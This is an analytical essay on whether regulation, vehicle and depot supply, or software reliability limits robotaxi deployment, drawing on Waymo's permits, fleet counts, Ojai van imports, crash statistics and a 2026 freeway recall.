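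The places still closed to robotaxis offer better support for this view. Waymo's list of cities where it drives or plans to drive includes Baltimore, Chicago, Minneapolis, Portland, St. Louis and Seattle, all of which are in the seven states where Axios reported failed bills. Waymo has put money and staff into places where it may have to wait for the law to change, which suggests that it would pay something for permission to operate there.

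Reverse causation is also hard to rule out for the places on this list. Legislators in Minnesota and Oregon took up the question when a company wanted to operate there, and the ordinances in Minneapolis and Portland concern test cars already on their streets. If Waymo had stayed away, those states might have had no bills to reject and would not be described as closed.

### California's approval of August 2026

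California divides approval of driverless taxi services between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and where. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers, after reviewing its passenger safety plan, including how a rider gets help. A company that changes its service enough to affect the plan must resubmit it.

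The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's latest expansion, gives the dates for that application and the ones before it.

| Expansion | DMV approves | Waymo files with the Commission | Commission approves | Days from DMV approval to filing | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 8 | 42 |
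| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 9 | 54 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 68 | 198 |

R Street called the 2026 approval fairly rapid by the standards of the state's bureaucracy, though it took almost five times as long as the one in 2024. San Diego's transit agency protested, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys and pointing to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say. On 1 May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety when the service breaks down. Waymo replied in two weeks, and nobody protested the reply. The Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice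 Letter Status* listed the application as suspended until 27 June for further review. Approval came seven weeks after that date.

Staff rejected the transit agency's protest because an earlier Commission decision had declined to give cities a veto. Sacramento, for example, issues no permits to driverless services and has no authority over them, according to the City of Sacramento's *Autonomous Vehicles*. California therefore already has much of what supporters of a national rulebook want for the country. Waymo still waited 198 days for an answer, so a single rulebook does not guarantee a fast one.

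Whether those days delayed Waymo depends on when it was ready. It had filed within nine days of the DMV's approval in 2024 and 2025, but this time it took 68 days. In March, Rancho Cordova Independent's *Waymo begins autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) quoted the DMV as saying that Waymo did not intend to start commercial service in the new areas before 1 May, so the first three months of the review probably did not delay it. The permit could have been the binding constraint for 105 days after that date.

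San Diego is the city where the permit was most likely the binding constraint. Waymo announced in November 2025 that it planned to serve the city the next year and was already training first responders (*From the road*). It carried its first public riders on 1 September 2026, 18 days after the approval, over an area of about 50 square miles (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*). A robotaxi service can't be set up from nothing in 18 days, so Waymo must have done most of the preparation during the review. The wait for approval seems to have delayed the launch.

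Waymo opened in Denver and Tampa on the same day as San Diego, and neither city needed California's approval, so Waymo may have planned one launch for all three. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that on the day of the approval, Waymo was still preparing for service in San Diego "later this summer". If the cars and depots were ready only at the end of August, the permit caused no delay. If they were ready on 1 May, it delayed San Diego by four months. The delay was somewhere between zero and four months, and the Denver and Tampa launches make a delay of less than two months more likely.

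Sacramento got the same permission on the same day, but Waymo did not start service there. Waymo announced that it had begun driving there manually in February, and in August it was still validating its technology in the city. R Street attributed the human drivers in the test cars to a legal requirement, and the *Independent* reported that Waymo's permits allowed testing with a safety driver. But the DMV had approved driverless deployment in the new areas the previous November. Whatever the exact terms of the test permits, the August approval gave Waymo the last state permission it needed to carry paying passengers. Waymo kept testing, so the permit was not the binding constraint in Sacramento that month.

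The approval covers roughly 40,000 square miles and 25 million people in 18 counties, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in a week, including Manhattan Beach and Torrance near Los Angeles, La Jolla in San Diego, and parts of Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Even if all 250 square miles had been in California, they would have made up 0.6 percent of the permitted area. That percentage exaggerates the unused room under the permit, because much of the permitted area is countryside where few people would hail a taxi, but the unused room is clearly large. *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo said deployment would take time because it first had to set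 up depots and charging.

That remark fits the argument about steps taken one after another. Waymo seems to have prepared in San Diego while it waited, but it still had much of the work to do in the rest of the new territory when the permit came, either because it held back until it was sure of the answer or because it had no plans to be there sooner. If Waymo had been waiting only for the law, it would have taken out leases in most of the 18 counties soon after the approval. It told reporters that expansion would be gradual.

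Some of the evidence for the permit's effect could also reflect Waymo's own plans. Waymo chose the areas, chose when to apply and told San Diego when to expect its service, so approvals and launches would fall close together even if Waymo's schedule determined both dates. If San Diego and Tampa get their cars from the same workshop, like the two cities in the earlier example, a delay in San Diego would hardly have changed the national total.

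### When a regulator takes a permit away

A company does not choose when it loses a permit, so withdrawals avoid part of this problem. In the summer of 2023, the DMV made Cruise halve its fleet after one of its robotaxis collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. That October, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her as it moved off. Cruise left out the dragging when it described the crash to regulators. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit after it learned of the dragging.

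Cruise's cars disappeared from San Francisco after California suspended its permit, as expected. This does not show that the permit was holding Cruise back before the crash, because any rule binds if a regulator makes it strict enough.

Events outside California are more informative. Cruise suspended its service nationwide, although California's DMV had no power in other states, and General Motors closed the business in December 2024. Texas and Arizona had not changed their laws, and Cruise still had permission to operate there, but it stopped after losing confidence in its cars and its relations with regulators.

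Arizona had faced a similar case in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's right to operate driverless vehicles but left the state's light rules in place for other companies, and Phoenix had a driverless service two years later. Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber how it monitored its safety drivers. If so, stricter rules might have protected the industry from the setback that followed, a benefit that companies asking for fewer rules can easily overlook.

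### Delivery drones

Drone delivery may be a better case for the view that rules bind. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2016 general rule for small drones, the pilot had to keep the aircraft in sight, and a company that wanted to fly farther needed special permission. One way to get it was to post observers along the route. If one observer can cover two miles, a six-mile route needs three people on the ground to deliver a parcel that may weigh less than a bag of groceries. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule that would let operators fly out of sight without a waiver each time.

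Under the old system, each FAA permission covered particular operations, so a drone company had to keep seeking new ones as it grew. In California, by contrast, one approval gave Waymo far more territory than it could use. An approval requirement is much more likely to set the pace of deployment when it applies again at every new site.

The observers are an expensive workaround, but like a driver kept in the cab, their presence doesn't clearly show that rules are the limit. They watch for other aircraft, and a company whose drones detect aircraft poorly would need them under any rule. Comparing one company's flights from sites where the FAA has dropped the requirement with its flights from sites where it hasn't would help show whether the rule is limiting deployment.

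### Rules and AI adoption in Europe

There are only a handful of driverless car and drone companies to compare. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger sample to study what drives firms to adopt AI. They used Eurostat's survey of firms with at least ten workers, covering 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They measured the share of firms in each industry that used any AI, and the share that used at least three of the seven kinds in the survey.

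Their measures of regulation do not include any permit to use AI. One covers rules that limit competition among suppliers of important inputs, such as energy, communications and business services. The others cover digital markets and the hiring and firing of workers. A simple comparison of countries would mix the effect of these rules with everything else that differs between, say, Denmark and Greece. So the economists asked whether a country's rules matter more in the industries most exposed to them. Leaving out the other influences they allow for, the equation has the form

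$$A_{cit} = \theta\,(R_c \times E_i) + \phi_c + \phi_i + \phi_t + \varepsilon_{cit}.$$

Here $A_{cit}$ is AI adoption in country $c$, industry $i$ and year $t$. $R_c$ is the strictness of the country's rules, and $E_i$ is the industry's exposure to them. For firing rules, exposure is how often the industry's workers change jobs. The three $\phi$ terms account for whatever is common to a country, an industry or a year, and $\varepsilon_{cit}$ is the unexplained remainder.

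A hypothetical example shows what $\theta$ measures. Suppose that in a country with loose firing rules, 11 percent of firms use AI in a high-turnover industry and 15 percent in a low-turnover one. In a country with strict rules, the figures are 6 and 14 percent. The gap between the industries is 4 points in the first country and 8 in the second, and under this method the extra 4 points count as the effect of the rules. The strict country's lower overall adoption does not affect the estimate.

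Cette and colleagues found that AI adoption was lower where any of the three kinds of rules was strict and the industry was heavily exposed to it. They measured the rules before 2021, so firms' use of AI in the five years studied cannot have caused them. This excludes one form of reverse causation, but countries with strict firing rules may share some other trait that also hurts high-turnover industries most.

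The survey also asked firms what obstacles they faced in using AI. Low adoption was most closely associated with mismatch, meaning missing data or expertise, incompatible equipment, or a sense that AI would not be useful. That link strengthened over the period, while the link with legal, ethical and privacy worries weakened. This counts against the idea that legal uncertainty was becoming the main obstacle for the average European firm. Like all complaints, these answers are imperfect evidence of what holds firms back. Cette and colleagues warn, for example, that firms may report a shortage of skills because they have started using more AI.

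The study barely covers permits for machines in public places. A haulage company that uses a chatbot to answer customers counts as an adopter, even if the law requires a driver in each of its lorries. One of Eurostat's seven categories covers machines that move by themselves, but the main measure of adoption combines all seven. The rules on energy suppliers may matter more to physical industries than to offices. If weak competition raises the price of electricity, costs will rise far more for a company that charges a fleet of vehicles than for one that pays for a chatbot, even where every permit arrives on time.

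## The view that vehicles, factories and depots bind

Waymo can update the software in all its cars within days, but adding cars takes much longer. In autumn 2025 it found that its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses, and between 5 and 17 November it installed a fix in all 3,067 of its driverless vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had added about half of those vehicles over the previous six months. For each one, Waymo had to buy a car, fit it with sensors and computers and ship it to a city, where staff charge, clean and park it for as long as it is in service.

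Lee (2025), in *Hardware is hard*, argued that hardware makes robot services slow and expensive to scale up. But the obstacle in the essay's opening anecdote was permission. Waymo was not allowed to serve Los Angeles airport, so Lee took a shuttle to the economy car park, walked to its edge and hailed a robotaxi there.

Depots also have to be built. Ming Maa, head of Moove AV, said a robotaxi company needs four to six of them in a mid-sized market, Axios reported. At Hauser's 4 to 12 megawatts each, that comes to 16 to 72 megawatts per city. Uber planned to spend $100 million on depots in three cities, and Terawatt Infrastructure, which builds charging sites, hoped to raise up to $1.5 billion for dozens more.

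### Fleet and trips

If Waymo is short of cars, riders should be waiting for each car it adds. Trips would then grow about as fast as the fleet, and trips per vehicle would stay flat. A rise in trips per vehicle would suggest that more riders are competing for too few cars, or that Waymo is dispatching its cars better. A fall would mean that new cars get fewer riders than the old ones did, so something besides the number of cars has started to limit trips.

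Waymo publishes no regular fleet count, but it owns every car it recalls and must tell federal regulators how many there are. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives 3,791 for April 2026, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for November. These counts include every vehicle able to drive itself, whether or not it carries riders. The figures for May 2025 come from Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing*. The trip figures for 2026 are Waymo's own round numbers, collected in FutureSearch's *waymo weekly paid rides q4 2026*, and the December 2025 figure is from Sacra, an investor-data site.

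| Date | Driverless vehicles | Paid trips a week | Trips per vehicle per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,500 | 250,000 | 167 |
| November to December 2025 | 3,067 | 450,000 | 147 |
| March to April 2026 | 3,791 | 500,000 | 132 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | over 500,000 | at least 111 |

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Waymo added about 2,290 cars and 250,000 weekly trips, or 109 weekly trips per added car. This is the closest outsiders can get to a robotaxi's shadow price, the value of adding one more car. It is about two-thirds of the average car's weekly trips at the start of the period, so an extra car was still worth having, but less than before.

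The last row is the hardest to interpret. Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July and October earnings calls, and in mid-November Waymo repeated that it was providing "over half a million" trips a week. Yet FutureSearch found that weekly driverless miles had risen by about half since the second quarter, to 6 million. If those cars drove as many miles per ride as Waymo's Californian fleet did in the third quarter, they gave about 735,000 rides a week, or 164 per vehicle. The true number is probably closer to 500,000 than to 735,000, with many of the extra miles driven empty, because Waymo announced reaching 500,000 and would probably have announced 700,000 too.

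The California data support that reading. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare new territory, or that the cars were poorly distributed after Waymo kept them off freeways for part of the summer.

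In September, Waymo's weekly rides in California rose about 24 percent above their July and August average. Its national fleet grew by only 18 percent between April and November, so it can't have added enough cars in California in a month to explain the increase. The cars it already had must have been able to give more rides during the summer than they did.

There may still be too few robotaxis at busy times. In June, Waymo began selling its most frequent riders a $29.99 monthly membership that lets them skip the line for pickups (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). A queue that people pay to skip would be a sign of scarcity, even if the cars drive many miles without passengers, because a fleet too small for Friday evening can still have few riders before dawn on Tuesday. But members also get 10 percent of their fares back as credit,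 so someone who spends $300 a month recovers the fee from the credit alone. The subscription is therefore weak evidence of a shortage.

Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo's fleet grew by roughly 260 vehicles a month in the six months to November 2025, then by 130 a month until April 2026, and by 100 a month after that. Growing from 4,488 to 20,000 in thirteen months would mean adding almost 1,200 a month.

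A shortage of cars would also explain why Waymo was so far from its target of a million weekly rides by the end of 2026, set in its *2025 year in review* (2025). At the May 2025 rate of 167 weekly trips per vehicle, a million rides need 6,000 cars, and Waymo had about three-quarters of that in November.

Part of the slowdown came from the supply of vehicles. Jaguar stopped making the I-PACE, the car behind most of Waymo's fleet, in December 2024. Waymo received its last delivery early in 2025, when it had 1,500 in service and planned to equip just over 2,000 more. By May 2026 it had 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system that the Jaguars carry, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The stock of Jaguars must have been nearly used up, and further growth depended on a new vehicle.

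### The Ojai vans

That vehicle is the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds in Ningbo. Waymo fits it with its own driving system in Mesa, Arizona. Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026) reports that ImportGenius, which analysed shipping documents for Forbes, found that more than 3,200 of the vans had come through the port of Los Angeles since 2024, over 2,600 of them in 2026. Waymo has not confirmed the number, but Zeekr has no other known American customer for the van.

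By early August, just over 300 of Waymo's Ojai vans were carrying riders. About 2,900 more, nine in ten of those imported, were not yet doing so. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) puts about 500 of them at a Waymo site in Arizona that month.

Work piles up before the slowest step in a process. Waymo had a stockpile of vans in August 2026, so another shipload would not have put more robotaxis on the road that month. Unless Waymo was building the stockpile on purpose, the limit was a later step.

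Slow fit-out could explain why the backlog of vans formed, but not why Waymo kept ordering more. Waymo had spoken of just over 100 Ojais in May, so it added about 200 in ten weeks. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly three years. A new van needs a new production line, which could explain a slow start. But the same plant had apparently been turning out some 260 Jaguars a month in 2025, and Waymo expects it to build tens of thousands of vehicles a year at full capacity. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company planned to have imported 5,100 vans by the end of the year. If Waymo had expected fit-out to stay slow, it would have told Zeekr to slow down too.

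The need for approval fits the evidence less well as the limit. California let Waymo charge for rides in the Ojai only from 14 August, and if that permission had been the limit, the number of Ojais in service should have jumped in the autumn. In November Waymo had 617 more driverless vehicles than the fifth-generation cars it had counted in May. Unless it had retired Jaguars, it had at most about 600 Ojais on the road, so it had added about 100 a month since August, hardly faster than before. Arizona also requires far less than California does, yet Waymo opened the Ojai to all its Phoenix customers only when it did so in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

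Software could have held the Ojai van back in all three cities. The recall filed in July covered every Waymo vehicle that could then use freeways without a driver, and all of them had the fifth-generation system. The Ojai has the sixth-generation system and could not yet use freeways without a driver. In Los Angeles or Phoenix, a robotaxi that can't use freeways is a poor replacement for one that can.

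Waymo may also have been saving vans for new cities. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to use them in Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego later in the year, and Waymo listed 15 more American cities as coming next. A hundred vans for each of those 15 would account for half the stockpile. But Waymo's recent launches were smaller. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) gives the fleets in Denver, San Diego and Tampa as "dozens" each, although Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up for rides there. If Waymo was holding vans for launches, its launch schedule was limiting deployment, not its supply of vans.

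A last possibility is that Waymo was stockpiling vans while it could still import them. Electrek reports that a Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese technology in connected vehicles takes effect for 2027, and the Ojai has to clear it. The vans arrive without connectivity, sensors or computers, so Waymo may be able to go on importing them. But a tighter rule could leave it short of vehicles until Hyundai delivered more of the American-built Ioniq 5, the other new car Waymo was adding, which was still rare on the road. If Waymo was stockpiling, the number of vans it had stored is weak evidence of how fast the Mesa plant works.

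Unfinished software and stockpiling fit these facts better than a missing permit does, and they can both be true. Import records for 2027 would help distinguish stockpiling from a slow workshop. If Waymo was stockpiling, shipments should fall sharply once the rule applies, while the fleet keeps growing from the stockpile. If the workshop was the limit, the Ojai fleet should grow faster as the new line improves, whatever happens to imports.

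### What the tariff reveals

Waymo pays a tariff on each Ojai, a van that costs $38,000 to $39,000 in China. CleanTechnica reports the rate as 102.5 percent and Forbes as 127.5 percent, which adds $39,000 to $50,000 per van. Paying that much extra for something is usually a sign that it is scarce.

| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | $75,000 | $38,000 to $39,000 |
| US tariff on Chinese vehicles | none | $39,000 to $50,000 |
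| Sensors and computers | over twice the Ojai's | under $20,000 to $25,000 |
| Estimates of the whole vehicle | $200,000 | $98,000 to $125,000 |

Morgan Stanley estimated the totals of $200,000 and $125,000, which The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* reports along with the base prices. The lower figure for the Ojai comes from Herger.

A company that pays $89,000 for a $39,000 van must expect to get at least $89,000 of value from it. The purchase is evidence of a vehicle bottleneck if the company is paying extra to have the van sooner. Hyundai has said it will build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, and the American-built ones avoid the tariff on Chinese cars. Suppose an equally good Hyundai costs $45,000 and arrives a year later (both figures are invented). If Waymo still buys the van, a year of earlier use must be worth at least $44,000 to it.

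That price would be believable for a car in service, but it makes no sense for a van that spends the year in a car park. Sacra estimates that Waymo was earning $355 million a year in February 2026, when it had perhaps 3,400 vehicles, or about $104,000 per vehicle before running costs. Waymo left 2,900 vans idle, so it can't have paid the tariff on them in order to use them immediately.

Waymo had reasons to pay the tariff other than a shortage of vehicles. Even with the tariff, an Ojai costs far less than a Jaguar did. Waymo had also spent years engineering its new hardware around this van, and dropping it would have wasted much of that work. If Waymo feared losing access to the van, it also paid partly to guard against that. The payment shows that Waymo expects to need many more vehicles, which makes vehicle supply a plausible next constraint, but it does not show that supply was binding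 in 2026.

Money wasn't obviously short either. The tariff on all 3,200 vans would be $125 million to $160 million. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The loan alone would buy 40,000 Ojais at $125,000 each. Investors may not stay this generous, since the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

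### New cities and their depots

Starting service in a new city can cost more than the cars. BCG, a consultancy, estimates that an operator spends $15 million to $30 million and takes up to two years to start commercial service in a new American city. For a fleet of 50 cars, that is $300,000 to $600,000 a car, several times the price of an Ojai, but for a fleet of 300 it is $50,000 to $100,000 a car.

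BCG also attributes most of this spending to software, connectivity, mapping and adapting the system to local streets, which counts against the hardware view. Charging sites, parking and staff take up to two years to set up, but regulatory approvals take just as long, and testing and mapping take six to eighteen months. The whole process takes two years if the operator does everything at once, but could take more than five if it does one step at a time.

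According to BCG, operators then add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city. Waymo has grown faster in Los Angeles, where Herger's table shows more than 900 cars two and a half years after the company got permission to charge for rides. But if Waymo added 300 cars a year in each of its 15 cities, it would gain 4,500 a year, less than a third of what it needs to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027.

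Whether electricity limits a robotaxi fleet depends partly on the fleet's size. Waymo's 4,488 vehicles drive 6 million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day each. If a car uses half a kilowatt-hour per mile, a round figure chosen for illustration, it needs about 95 kilowatt-hours a day. A 4-megawatt depot whose chargers are busy a third of the time delivers about 32,000 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for about 340 cars. On the same assumptions, a launch fleet of 50 needs only about 0.6 megawatts.

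So a shortage of power can't easily explain why Waymo opened in Denver or Tampa with dozens of cars. A shortage could matter a great deal for a fleet of 20,000, which would need about 60 such depots, and more if each has to be near its riders. Voltera's ten sites, which total 40 megawatts, could charge about 3,400 cars. Grid connections look like a future limit that Waymo has to work on now.

Axios reported in the spring that Lyft had just started building an 80,000-square-foot depot in Nashville for Waymo's cars. By September, Waymo had more than 100 cars in the city. Either Lyft built the depot quickly or Waymo could run the first hundred cars without it.

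### Do firms hold back because they doubt the rules?

People who blame regulation can reasonably reply that it may also explain a shortage of factories or depots, because a company that doubts it will be allowed to operate builds fewer of them. The same doubt could make capital look scarce. John Casesa, an investment banker at Guggenheim Securities, told Axios that there was more money for these projects than companies to invest in, but that investors wanted to see a profitable business first.

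The vans are evidence against the reply. Most of the 2,600 that arrived in 2026 must have landed before California let Waymo charge for rides in them, so Waymo bought them without waiting for the permit. Uncertainty about rules can speed up investment as well as delay it, and worry about a separate rule on Chinese technology may have made Waymo buy sooner.

Depots, unlike vehicles, can't be moved. If San Diego had refused permission, Waymo could have sent its vans to Tampa, but it would have been stuck with any lease it had signed in San Diego. Uncertainty about one city's rules should therefore hold back land and grid connections there much more than it holds back vehicles, and the reply is strongest where Waymo was still waiting for permission.

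The case that doubt about the rules limits deployment is weaker in Texas, where the rules have been settled for years. Herger's table shows more than 300 Waymos in Austin in September 2026, 100 in Dallas, just over 50 in Houston and dozens in San Antonio. San Francisco and Los Angeles, under much more demanding rules, had more than 2,100 between them, over half the fleet. Waymo has been in California longer and has more riders there, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of doubt, but it does show that settled rules alone were not enough to produce a large fleet in a city.

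The dates of grid applications and depot leases would separate the two explanations better than fleet sizes do. If construction is the limit, operators would apply for grid connections and sign leases well before the permit arrives, and still be waiting for the electricity company afterwards. If doubt is the limit, applications would surge just after approval, and states with settled rules would already have depots with spare capacity. Utilities and landlords hold these dates. For the 18 Californian counties that opened to Waymo on 14 August, the most useful figure would be the number of grid applications Waymo had filed before that day.

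## The view that reliability and data bind

A company with permits, vans and depots must still decide that its cars can drive with nobody at the wheel. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that better AI models alone will not get a company to that point. He made this argument in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* and in Waymo's blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

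Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, none of which Waymo named, are all building "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Thirumalai said that Waymo had tried this and that such systems alone did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Even the largest models sometimes make things up, and while a chatbot's user can ask again, a car cannot undo a move it has made. Waymo therefore runs a second system on board, which checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

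The other part of the argument is about experience. Waymo rehearses rare events in simulation, but holds that a system matures only when it drives with no human in the car. A person behind the wheel corrects small problems without noticing, so these problems can go undetected in supervised driving.

Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster path. Thirumalai argues both that rivals' cars can't yet drive well enough and that a company can't know its cars are good enough without a great deal of driving. A better model could quickly overturn the first claim, but the second applies however good the model is.

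### How many clean miles are enough

Suppose a car has a serious failure once in $N$ miles on average, and that failures are independent of one another. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/N}.$$

To have 95 percent confidence that a car's true failure rate is below one in $N$ miles, a tester has to drive $n$ miles without a failure, where $n$ is large enough that a car failing at that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. That gives $e^{-n/N} = 0.05$, so $n = N \ln 20$, or about $3N$.

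The table applies this to four kinds of event. The first three human rates are the benchmarks Waymo uses for surface streets in its five longest-running markets. The fourth is the 2022 national rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The final column assumes a test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 190 miles a day, the average for Waymo's fleet in November.

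| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 6 weeks |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 14 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 2 years |
| Death | 0.0134 | 224 million | 32 years |

So a small company can show within a few months that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but it can't show the same for deaths before it deploys a large fleet. It would need at least 224 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises from $3N$ to about $4.7N$, or 354 million miles. To show a death rate 80 percent below the human one, a company needs 1.1 billion miles without a death, which would take Waymo more than three and a half years at its November pace.

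A short record with no serious crashes is easy to overrate. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta with no crash that caused serious injury or death. Waymo would have expected 1.2 such crashes from human drivers over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 30 percent chance of having none.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. If every release restarted the count, no company could ever collect enough miles. Waymo pools miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few in each group. That is reasonable when a new release resembles the old one, but pooled miles are weak evidence about a release that changes how the car behaves on one kind of road.

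Simulation can replace some of the miles driven on real roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people caused all of these crashes, so the method can't reveal a mistake that no human driver makes and no engineer has thought to simulate.

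Showing that a system is unsafe takes far less driving than showing that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a driving system that anyone can download, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Software good enough to drive alone was still scarce in 2026, as the reliability view predicts.

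A given error rate also becomes harder to tolerate as a fleet grows. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would make an error that happens once in ten million miles about every 12 days. A fleet of 20,000 equally reliable cars, each driving the same distance, would make it between two and three times a week. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations for which they have no script. Regulators and newspapers react to the number of incidents, so a company that wants to grow fivefold may need to cut its error rate to a fifth to avoid a stronger reaction.

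### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes, against the number expected | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
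| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages. Waymo plots its intervals without printing the numbers, so the intervals in the table come from a standard calculation for rare counts (the exact Poisson interval) and assume the human benchmark has no error. Even at the end of each interval least favorable to Waymo, its cars had far fewer crashes of every kind than human drivers would have had.

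The crash data comes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, researchers used police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figure, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. They didn't adjust the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, so those two comparisons may understate Waymo's advantage.

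The benefit varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category because it has driven too few miles to judge them. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside who could be hurt, but airbags go off in empty cars too, and the airbag figures show a similar gain. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluation, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo does publish its crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

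The evidence for the rest of the industry is thinner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it uses no mileage data, so it compares only the mix of crash types. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or damage fell from 9.4 per million driverless miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage grew 3.3-fold. It had to estimate total mileage by scaling up Waymo's own milestones, using a guess at Waymo's market share.

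### The freeway episode

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By the following autumn, it offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 service areas, according to ABC 10News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

NHTSA's recall papers describe Waymos driving into work zones on three days in spring 2026. On 11 April, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned freeway work zone. On 19 April, five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where crews were working. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

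In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. The software had failed to recognise work zones, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, every car had new software, which also slows the car when it detects a possible work zone. Driverless cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and freeway rides for passengers resumed gradually from late July.

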